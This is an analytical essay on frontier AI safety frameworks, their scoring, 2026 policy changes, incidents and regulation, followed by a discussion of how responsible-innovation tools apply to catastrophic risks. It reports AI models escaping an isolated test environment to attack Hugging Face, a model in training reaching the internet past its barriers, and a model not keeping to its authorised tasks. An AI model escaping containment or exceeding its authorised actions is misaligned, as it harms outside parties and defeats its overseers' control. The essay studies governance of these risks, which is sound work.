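A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that requires safeguards, or a halt, if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. It is the nearest thing such companies have to a stage gate. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, more companies promised to write one, and twelve eventually did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six others that had promised one but not produced it, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

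The policies differ in detail, but a typical gate works like this:

1. The company chooses a danger, such as cyberattacks, and describes an ability that would make its model seriously dangerous in that respect. This description is the threshold.
2. It tests its models at set times, trying to bring out everything they can do. A test that underestimates a model is worse than useless, because it gives the company false confidence.
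3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have safeguards of a matching standard before it goes further.
4. If it doesn't have them, it stops deployment or development until it does.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. As with SPICE, the aim is to set the conditions before anyone is impatient to continue.

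OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. The company believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

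Companies should act before a model reaches the dangerous level, because they test only at intervals. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70, and scores can rise by 15 points between tests, a company that waits for a score of 70 could miss the danger for almost the whole interval. It would need its safeguards ready once a model scored 55. If progress sped up, that margin would be too small.

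The main difference from SPICE is who decides. In SPICE, EPSRC controlled the money and appointed an independent panel. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The company therefore sets the conditions, runs the tests and judges the results, and it stands to gain from a favourable judgement.

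### What the policies commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. No company reached 50% in any of the four areas.

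| Area | Median | Highest company score | All the best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

The last column gives the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best answer to each criterion from any of the twelve. It would score three times the median. This is a better criticism than the low scores, because AI companies can reasonably say that aviation had decades to develop its methods, but that doesn't explain why they lack practices their competitors have already adopted.

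The scores measure only what a company wrote, so a careless company with a detailed policy would do well. They also don't measure whether a threshold is in the right place. SaferAI scored the policies against a standard its staff had helped to write, and it had contributed to the policy of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose that contribution and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

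Of the four dimensions of responsible innovation, the policies do best on anticipation. They exist because companies took dangers seriously before any catastrophe had happened. Most cover two to four kinds of danger, usually including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But almost every company scored zero on having a process to discover dangers it hadn't already listed. Only Meta and xAI stood out for publishing concrete scenarios of how harm might happen, and no company published a probability or severity for any scenario. Cohere left out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously partly because research on it was methodologically immature. This reasoning reverses Price's rule about the burden of proof, and would excuse a company from preparing for any danger that nobody had yet studied well.

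The policies do worse on reflexivity. A threshold marks the point at which a model is too dangerous to continue without more protection, but the company does not have to explain at that point why it is building the model or who will benefit. The policies also provide little internal challenge, and an organisation is unlikely to question its own assumptions if nobody is responsible for doing so. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

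On inclusion, the companies consult experts widely but hardly consult the public. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Such testers do valuable work by looking for ways to make a model behave in unintended ways, and a varied group will probably find more problems. However, they examine a product that the company has already decided to build, while a citizens' jury might have asked how much risk the public should bear for it.

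Responsiveness is the hardest dimension to judge from a document. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and didn't make clear who could veto a decision. Thresholds also do little to constrain a company that can change them after a model exceeds them. An early example is xAI, whose draft policy contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them, and in August it published a final policy without those thresholds.

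### The policies under pressure in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, which had scored highest. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic offered published safety plans and regular risk reports in place of the pledge.

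This change makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that stops alone loses its influence and someone else builds the dangerous model anyway. But the pledge was most valuable in a close race between companies that all lack adequate safeguards, and the new condition excludes that situation. If every developer will pause only when it is well ahead, at most one can ever be in a position to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that judging risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

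In July, OpenAI was evaluating two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it believed was isolated. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the models got out, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents, copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, had joined the attack.

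This happened during a test of the models' cyber abilities. Developers run such tests before release to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a check at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, much as the review of the H5N1 papers came too late to prevent the creation of the viruses. OpenAI's Critical level did apply during development, but the company placed no model at that level until September.

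In response, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, because it could not rule out that the model would reach the Critical level. That last pause, at least, was the kind of response the threshold was meant to produce.

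On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet despite the barriers around it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), whose headline includes the phrase "kill switch failed", links this incident to a second, broader pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). The company later built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to shut itself down. Collingridge would have recognised this as a literal form of corrigibility. It is troubling that the company built the system only after two incidents.

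Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks it was authorised to do. This is the best evidence so far that a company's own pre-release checks can work. OpenAI found a problem before release and gave up a planned product, although outsiders could not tell how many models with similar problems had passed those checks.

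Anthropic also behaved better than its new policy might suggest. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It paused without having made a firm pledge to do so, which suggests that a policy's wording matters less than what the company's leaders fear at the time. This is not entirely reassuring, because those fears can fade and the leaders may then be less willing to pause.

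Apart from the pause on Astra, these changes mostly followed visible failures. OpenAI has since tried to apply its gate earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a binding rule.

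ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also agreed in November to let four outside organisations examine its work. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

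This resembles socio-technical integration research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), thinks the programme falls well short of that. She says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restriction on conversations is serious. An assessor would have needed to talk to the *Challenger* engineers to learn of their doubts, which would not have shown up in a test of the finished rocket.

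### Hard and soft law

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework, which must cover models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what would count as a violation is legally unclear.

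A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices matched the California and EU rules. The framework overlaps with the company's older policy, which OpenAI keeps for its own approach and for practices that go beyond the law. The older policy may also define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping two documents lets OpenAI change its voluntary policy freely as it learns more, but the more ambitious commitments could end up in that policy, which is harder to enforce.

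The EU has meanwhile postponed other parts of the AI Act. According to The National Law Review, a law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties on "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems are used for purposes such as recruitment, so the delay mostly affects what companies call responsible AI.

The US federal government has relied on soft law. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It has had some effect, since OpenAI said that its agreements with the four assessors supported its commitments under the accord. But Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators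 before they signed, so the accord may have reinforced that decision more than it caused it.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

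According to CBS News, Bonta's case relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, both far older than frontier AI. He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, a published safety policy would gain legal force as a statement to the public, regardless of the fines under SB 53. General laws would then have served some of the purposes people expected AI-specific laws to serve, as defenders of the common law predict. The harm in this case was small enough for a court to address after it occurred.

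On 30 November OpenAI proposed rules for the whole industry. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), describes a series of shared capability thresholds. Before crossing each one, developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate, starting with proof that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI also wants to limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. It says it would rather forgo superintelligence than risk losing control of the future.

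Shared thresholds would address the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge, because a cautious company would no longer have to stop alone. OpenAI makes this argument and says it accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused in September. But the proposal needs a way to check that each company has met the conditions, a penalty for any company that goes ahead without meeting them, and a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. It describes perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for AI, but acknowledges that such a score doesn't show whether people can control the model.

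## Which proposals carry over to catastrophic risk

OpenAI's proposed thresholds would apply a stage gate, like the one EPSRC used for SPICE, to a catastrophic risk. Other tools for steering ordinary research could also help reduce such risks, but some would need large changes first.

### The argument for transfer

Research that could cause catastrophic harm and research that could cause ordinary harm involve the same laboratories, funders, journals and companies. One safety officer may be responsible for both a virus that could start a pandemic and a solvent that could poison a technician. If that officer gets better at listening to worried students, both risks should fall.

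Sundaram makes the fullest case for this view. She counts funders, universities, companies, professional bodies and individual scientists among those who steer research. In 2014 Brundage suggested a more cautious version of the argument to Beckstead: general frameworks for responsible innovation might reduce catastrophic risks, but might not be enough over a longer period. He valued them mainly for pointing people to good questions.

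The argument gives a good reason to expect a tool to reduce both kinds of risk, but not by enough. A tool could halve the number of accidents and still leave an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Tools for ordinary harms also tend to rely on five conditions that a catastrophe may break:

1. People can correct errors. A city can rebuild a bad road junction, but nobody can recall the radio message that astronomers sent from Arecibo in 1974.
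2. The typical case is informative. Engineers learn about serious car crashes from thousands of minor ones. The Arecibo message went to stars 25,000 light years away, so, as Baum points out, no reply could arrive for about 50,000 years. The silence so far is no evidence that sending it was safe.
3. It is enough for nearly everyone to comply. If 98% of factories filter their waste, the river will be fairly clean. If 98% of capable laboratories refuse to make a mirror bacterium, one of the others may still make it.
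4. People can share information. A report on why a bridge fell helps other engineers, while a report on how a virus became deadlier may help an attacker.
5. Courts can hold someone liable afterwards. This requires a working court, surviving victims and a defendant who can pay.

Few dangers break all five, though mirror bacteria could. Global warming does not. It grows with the number of polluters, so near-universal compliance would largely solve it, and scientists can discuss it openly.

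| Tool | What it relies on most | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Stage gates | Correcting errors, if the gate comes late | In changed form, with a stricter gate before any irreversible step |
| Scenario work | Sharing information, in a few cases | Almost whole |
| Social scientists in laboratories | Correcting errors and sharing information | In changed form, with a duty to report some dangers |
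| Codes and pledges | Near-universal compliance being enough | Whole for many accidents, but otherwise only with outside enforcement |
| Coordinating committees | Correcting errors and sharing information | In changed form, with binding rules considered first |
| Public deliberation | Sharing information | In changed form, for values and limits |
| Liability and insurance | Someone to sue who can pay | Not at all for the worst harms, but penalties for unsafe conduct can help |

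### Stage gates, scenarios and social scientists

A stage gate works for catastrophic risk as long as the decision comes before the harm. A funder of ordinary research can put a gate late in a project and stop the work if it is going badly. For mirror bacteria, the gate has to come before anyone makes a living cell, and may need to come several steps earlier, while the remaining work is still too hard for someone else to finish.

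The panel also has to be more reliable. Suppose it wrongly approves one dangerous project in 20. In ordinary research, somebody will probably notice the mistake later and stop the project, but if the harm is irreversible, stopping the project later won't undo it. Requiring approval from a second panel with the same error rate would reduce wrongly approved dangerous projects to 1 in 400 if the panels made their mistakes independently, but the same misleading application could easily fool both.

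The builders of the first atomic bomb faced a decision like this in 1945. Some of the physicists feared that the Trinity test explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged the chance to be exceptionally small, and the test went ahead. Their report, which Baum quotes, called further work on the question "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The physicists were right to ask about the worst case, but they worked for a project that was trying to finish a weapon during a war. An independent panel might also have approved the test, but it would have had less reason to want a particular answer.

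Scenario work needs the fewest changes, because a team can imagine a disaster without a record of earlier ones. The team should keep at least one severe scenario even if it seems unlikely. It can also use the scenario to test the checkpoints argument, by working out what people would see at each stage and who could then stop the work. The main limit is that a detailed attack scenario could be an information hazard.

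Social scientists could be particularly useful in laboratories that study dangerous viruses. Sundaram observes that pathogen researchers follow safety law but seem to do little broader work on ethics or society. Warnings have usually come from outsiders, such as specialists in biosecurity or epidemiology. A visiting social scientist could raise such concerns earlier, while the researchers are still choosing an experiment.

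A visitor who learns of something alarming faces a conflict. If she reports it, the researchers may stop confiding in her, and if she doesn't, her friendly questions may achieve nothing. Doctors handle a similar conflict by promising confidentiality with stated exceptions. A visitor could likewise agree at the start on a short list of experiments that she would have to report to someone with the power to stop them.

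### Codes, pledges and compliance

Suppose 20 laboratories could do a dangerous experiment and have agreed not to. Each year, each laboratory has an independent 98% chance of keeping the agreement. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.67, over one year and 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 0.02, over ten years.

On average, there would be four breaches in those ten years. This would be an excellent result for an agreement on dumping chemical waste, because the harm grows with the number of breaches and nearly all the waste would stay out of the river. The same agreement would be badly inadequate if a single breach could cause a catastrophe. For a 99% chance of ten years without a breach, each laboratory would need about a 99.995% chance of complying each year, which means one breach in roughly 20,000 years of a laboratory's work.

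However, a breach that could cause a catastrophe usually won't. If each breach had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, the risk over ten years would be about 4% at 80% compliance and about 0.4% at 98%. A code that raised compliance from 80% to 98% would therefore remove nine-tenths of the risk. The transfer argument works well for dangers of this kind, which probably include many laboratory accidents.

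The laboratories may also not be independent. Suppose they all relied on one supplier, which enforced the agreement perfectly in 98% of years and failed completely in the others. The chance of ten years without a breach would be 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%. This is a strong reason to tie a code to something that everyone needs, such as a material, a grant or publication in a leading journal. Frontier safety frameworks mostly lack this advantage, because each company writes and enforces its own.

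Sundaram also wants professional bodies' codes to include responsibility to the wider world. She notes that they mostly deal with conduct inside a discipline, such as plagiarism, discrimination and consent from research participants. The change would take little effort, and it could help junior scientists object to a project by citing a rule instead of their own opinion.

### The unilateralist's curse

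Agreements can fail even when everyone is careful and well-meaning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

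The unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can act alone. The group will do harmful things too often, because only one person has to overestimate the benefits. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so because he thought a few would do little harm and provide some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

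In the paper's model, each of *N* people estimates how much a project would benefit everyone. Their estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

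P = 1 − 0.841<sup>*N*</sup>

This comes to about 50% for four people and 97% for 20. Groups can often make good judgements by averaging their members' opinions, but here the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

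Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts, though people may still disagree, and the information may be too dangerous to share. The second is for each person to demand a larger apparent benefit before acting alone. If the true values of projects vary around zero as widely as people's errors do, each person in a group of two should act only when her estimate exceeds 0.54, and each person in a group of four only when it exceeds 1. The third is for each person to defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote, even when she thinks the group is wrong. The molecular biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 similarly waited for a joint decision.

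It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote limited to people able to do the project would exclude anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. It may also exclude millions of people whom the project would affect. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't settle them. Scholars of responsible innovation could help, since they have long experience of deciding whom to include.

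The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one of several panels can block a project, the panels together will block good projects too often. Giving each panel a veto may still be justified for work on mirror bacteria, but it would be a poor way to govern ordinary vaccine research.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this problem themselves, with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also suggest that strong pressure to conform may once have made some unilateral action useful, and that this pressure is now weaker in science. The objection is persuasive for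 most research, because other scientists can refute a maverick's mistaken claims. It is much weaker for an engineered virus, because proving a scientist wrong doesn't stop a virus that has already escaped.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. Someone who allows for her own fallibility and for the number of other people who could act will be more cautious. This agrees with the remedy of demanding a larger benefit before acting, but it requires her to recognise that she is in such a situation and to know roughly how many others are in it too.

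### Small, unorganised groups

These remedies work best for a few well-meaning laboratories that know about each other, and much less well if thousands of strangers have the means to cause a catastrophe. If each of 20,000 people had a 99.99% chance of keeping a norm in a given year, there would still be about an 86% chance of at least one breach that year.

A well-meaning stranger could still follow one of the norms that Bostrom and colleagues propose without meeting the others who are able to act. She would imagine a vote among them all and go ahead only if the majority would agree. But she may misjudge what the others think, and someone who wants to cause harm will ignore the norm.

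The most practical response is to control something these people all need, as companies do when they screen DNA orders, but screening fails if people can make the DNA at home. Defensive technologies such as better vaccines don't depend on compliance, but they may not be ready in time. The surveillance that Bostrom described would itself be dangerous. Brundage knew of no framework for this case in 2014, and none of these measures amounts to one.

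### Committees, liability and insurance

A coordinating committee would still be useful for finding gaps. For example, it might notice that the American policy on mirror bacteria doesn't bind companies that take no federal money. But Marchant and Wallach wanted their committees to try soft law first. If a danger is irreversible, the first clear sign that soft law is insufficient could be the catastrophe itself, so the committee would have to consider binding rules from the start. It would also need foreign members, and some members would need security clearances.

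Liability for harm doesn't carry over to the worst cases, because no company or insurer could pay for the damage. Sundaram concludes that extreme risks may be "a market failure in every conceivable sense".

A government can still punish unsafe conduct before it leads to disaster. Suppose each breach of a safety rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is £10 million. A company worth £50 million couldn't pay for the disaster, but it could pay a £10 million fine for the breach. If inspectors caught every breach, this fine would give the company the right incentive. The fine would need to be £20 million if they caught half of breaches, and £100 million, more than the company is worth, if they caught one in ten. The approach therefore depends on good inspections, some of which insurers could carry out if cover was compulsory.

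### Public deliberation on catastrophic risk

Members of the public have already deliberated about at least one danger that could kill everyone. The asteroid forum that Brundage compared with the White House's AI workshops took place in November 2014, with 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. According to *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015), the organisers recruited people to match each state's population and limited the number of space enthusiasts. Participants sat in groups of six to eight, each with a trained facilitator.

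The groups considered how to find asteroids and how to respond to ten scenarios. In one, a "planet-killing" asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years. The organisers then changed the details, for example by raising the chance to 50% or delaying the impact. The groups could do nothing, use civil defence, slowly pull the asteroid off course, hit it with a spacecraft, or set off a nuclear explosion.

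About 88% of participants chose space-based telescopes to look for asteroids. Nuclear explosions were the most popular response overall, closely followed by hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft and by civil defence. But many participants were reluctant to use nuclear weapons unless a very large impact was likely, and a few refused even for a planet-killer. Participants preferred an international partnership, with NASA playing a critical part, to leaving the work to private companies.

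This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can reason about unlikely disasters and change their answers as the probability changes. The coordinator of the network that ran the forums says in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that participants named twice as many plausible governance problems as the background material gave them. He had an interest in the forums looking successful, but NASA's planetary defence officer, Lindley Johnson, also found them valuable. Johnson thought they were the only time in 40 years of government service that he had talked directly with the public.

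The effect on policy is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the forums seem to have contributed to the creation of NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which opened in 2016. However, NASA's inspector general had criticised the organisation of the agency's asteroid programme two months before the forums. The NASA team also limited the discussion of its asteroid-capture mission to how to do it, and avoided the question of why. A scholar of responsible innovation would want the public to discuss both.

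Asteroids are also an unusually easy case because nobody profits from creating the risk and most information about them is safe to share. A forum on research into a dangerous virus would have to deal with scientists and companies that wanted the research to continue, and might have to leave out some of the evidence.

Most public deliberation on AI has been more recent. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025, alongside a survey of 734 people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an exercise in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions. The organisers compared their answers with those of control groups. In another forum, reported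 by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, participants favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial uses, but open to them with safeguards. The two American projects show that people can deliberate about AI, but both exercises mainly concerned harms that courts and regulators could correct.

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried to involve the public in deciding which AI risks to test for. For *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, it wrote statements about making AI safe, asked people to vote on them, and planned to use the answers to guide evaluations. Companies could use a similar method to choose which dangers their frontier safety frameworks cover.

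In biology, the discussion is still largely among specialists. Undark's podcast *Risky Science and Public Consent* (2024) asked whether the public should decide if gain-of-function research takes place. But the participants at an October 2025 meeting on mirror life in Washington were scientists, biosafety officers, policy analysts, ethicists and congressional staff, according to the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

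*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a sensible division of work. Xiyue thinks citizens' assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk to accept and to judging afterwards whether officials acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, expert knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. Officials would have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could limit their powers in advance, which would partly answer Cremer and Kemp's worry about emergency powers. Judging officials afterwards is less useful for an existential catastrophe, so an assembly would need to review near misses instead.

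Experts would still have to explain AI well enough for the assembly to judge it. Buhmann and Fieseler, in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, distinguish between what companies keep secret, what only experts understand and what even the developers can't trace. Disclosure rules can help with company secrets and good teaching can help with difficult ideas, but neither helps with what the developers themselves don't understand. Citizens can still decide whether developers should go ahead with a system that even the developers don't understand.

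Assemblies usually represent one country, but a global catastrophe would affect every country. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out options for including people from around the world, based on interviews and workshops in 2024. A global assembly would be fairer to the people at risk, but it would still need a way to influence the governments and companies that control the technology.

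### Openness and information hazards

Responsible innovation values openness because people can't question research they don't know about. Secrecy also protects incompetent officials and careless companies. Cremer and Kemp argue that American nuclear secrecy weakened democratic control and did not clearly stop the weapons from spreading. But nobody can withdraw hazardous information once it is public.

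Secrets are also vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because anyone who knows one can reveal it. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb.

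In the early 2000s, after two studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of journals tried a middle course. They agreed to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse and to seek outside advice about publishing it. This reduces the chance that one enthusiastic editor will decide for everyone, but an author can still post the paper online.

Managed access lets people who need the withheld details apply for them. Applicants prove their identity, explain their purpose and accept conditions, and someone records what they receive. This would let vaccine researchers use a dangerous result without making it public.

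American advisers wanted a system like this for the H5N1 papers, so that scientists with a legitimate need could see the missing methods. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up quickly enough for those papers. The system therefore needs to be in place before a dangerous result arrives, with agreement on who will run it and which countries' scientists may apply.

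Managed access is easier with AI. A company can let people use a model on its own computers without giving them a copy, then refuse dangerous requests and withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. It can't do either once people have downloaded the model. But managed access also gives the company a great deal of power over outside researchers, some of whom want to criticise it, so an independent body should help decide who gets access.

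No arrangement of this kind can keep a secret forever, since each new reader might leak it. Delay is still valuable if people use the time to develop a defence. The body in charge should also have to justify each restriction again after a fixed period, so that secrecy doesn't last merely because nobody has reviewed it.

### What worst-case analysis could add to responsible innovation

Responsible innovation could borrow the habit of asking how bad the worst plausible outcome would be and whether anyone could reverse it. British researchers who filled in EPSRC's risk registers mainly listed dangers to their own health. The National Academies record one speaker's similar concern that assessments of gain-of-function research should go beyond laboratory workers to cover people living nearby and the whole world. A funder could easily add those two groups to its forms.

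The question can be useful even for a small project. In 2013 the Lone Signal project sent radio messages towards nearby stars, and it paid Baum to help analyse whether this was dangerous. The analysis found no significant risk because the signals were no stronger than the radio waves already leaking from television and radio broadcasts. Although the project funded the analysis, outsiders could check the reasoning. The analysis also gave a clear condition for reviewing the decision, since its argument would not apply to a more powerful transmitter.

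Most projects have no plausible route to catastrophe, so a full analysis of each would waste time. A funder could start with a short screening question. Screening 1,000 applications at ten minutes each would take one person about four weeks. Only the few worrying applications would need expert review. That review should also consider how many other groups could do the same work, because a safe laboratory might publish a method that a careless one would copy.

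Scholars of responsible innovation already ask whether people could get the same benefit in another way, and worst-case analysis can also give that question more weight. Baum contrasts technologies that could fail catastrophically with others, such as nuclear fusion power and sustainable design, that could bring large benefits without a significant risk of catastrophe. When a project's worst case is very bad, a safer alternative could be worth choosing even if it costs more or takes longer.

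Safety measures need the same scrutiny. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe will itself do harm. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is a good reason to ask what could go wrong with a new power before granting it, though it doesn't prove that the provisions caused the deaths. Public deliberation could help, because people who would live under the new power may notice dangers its designers missed.
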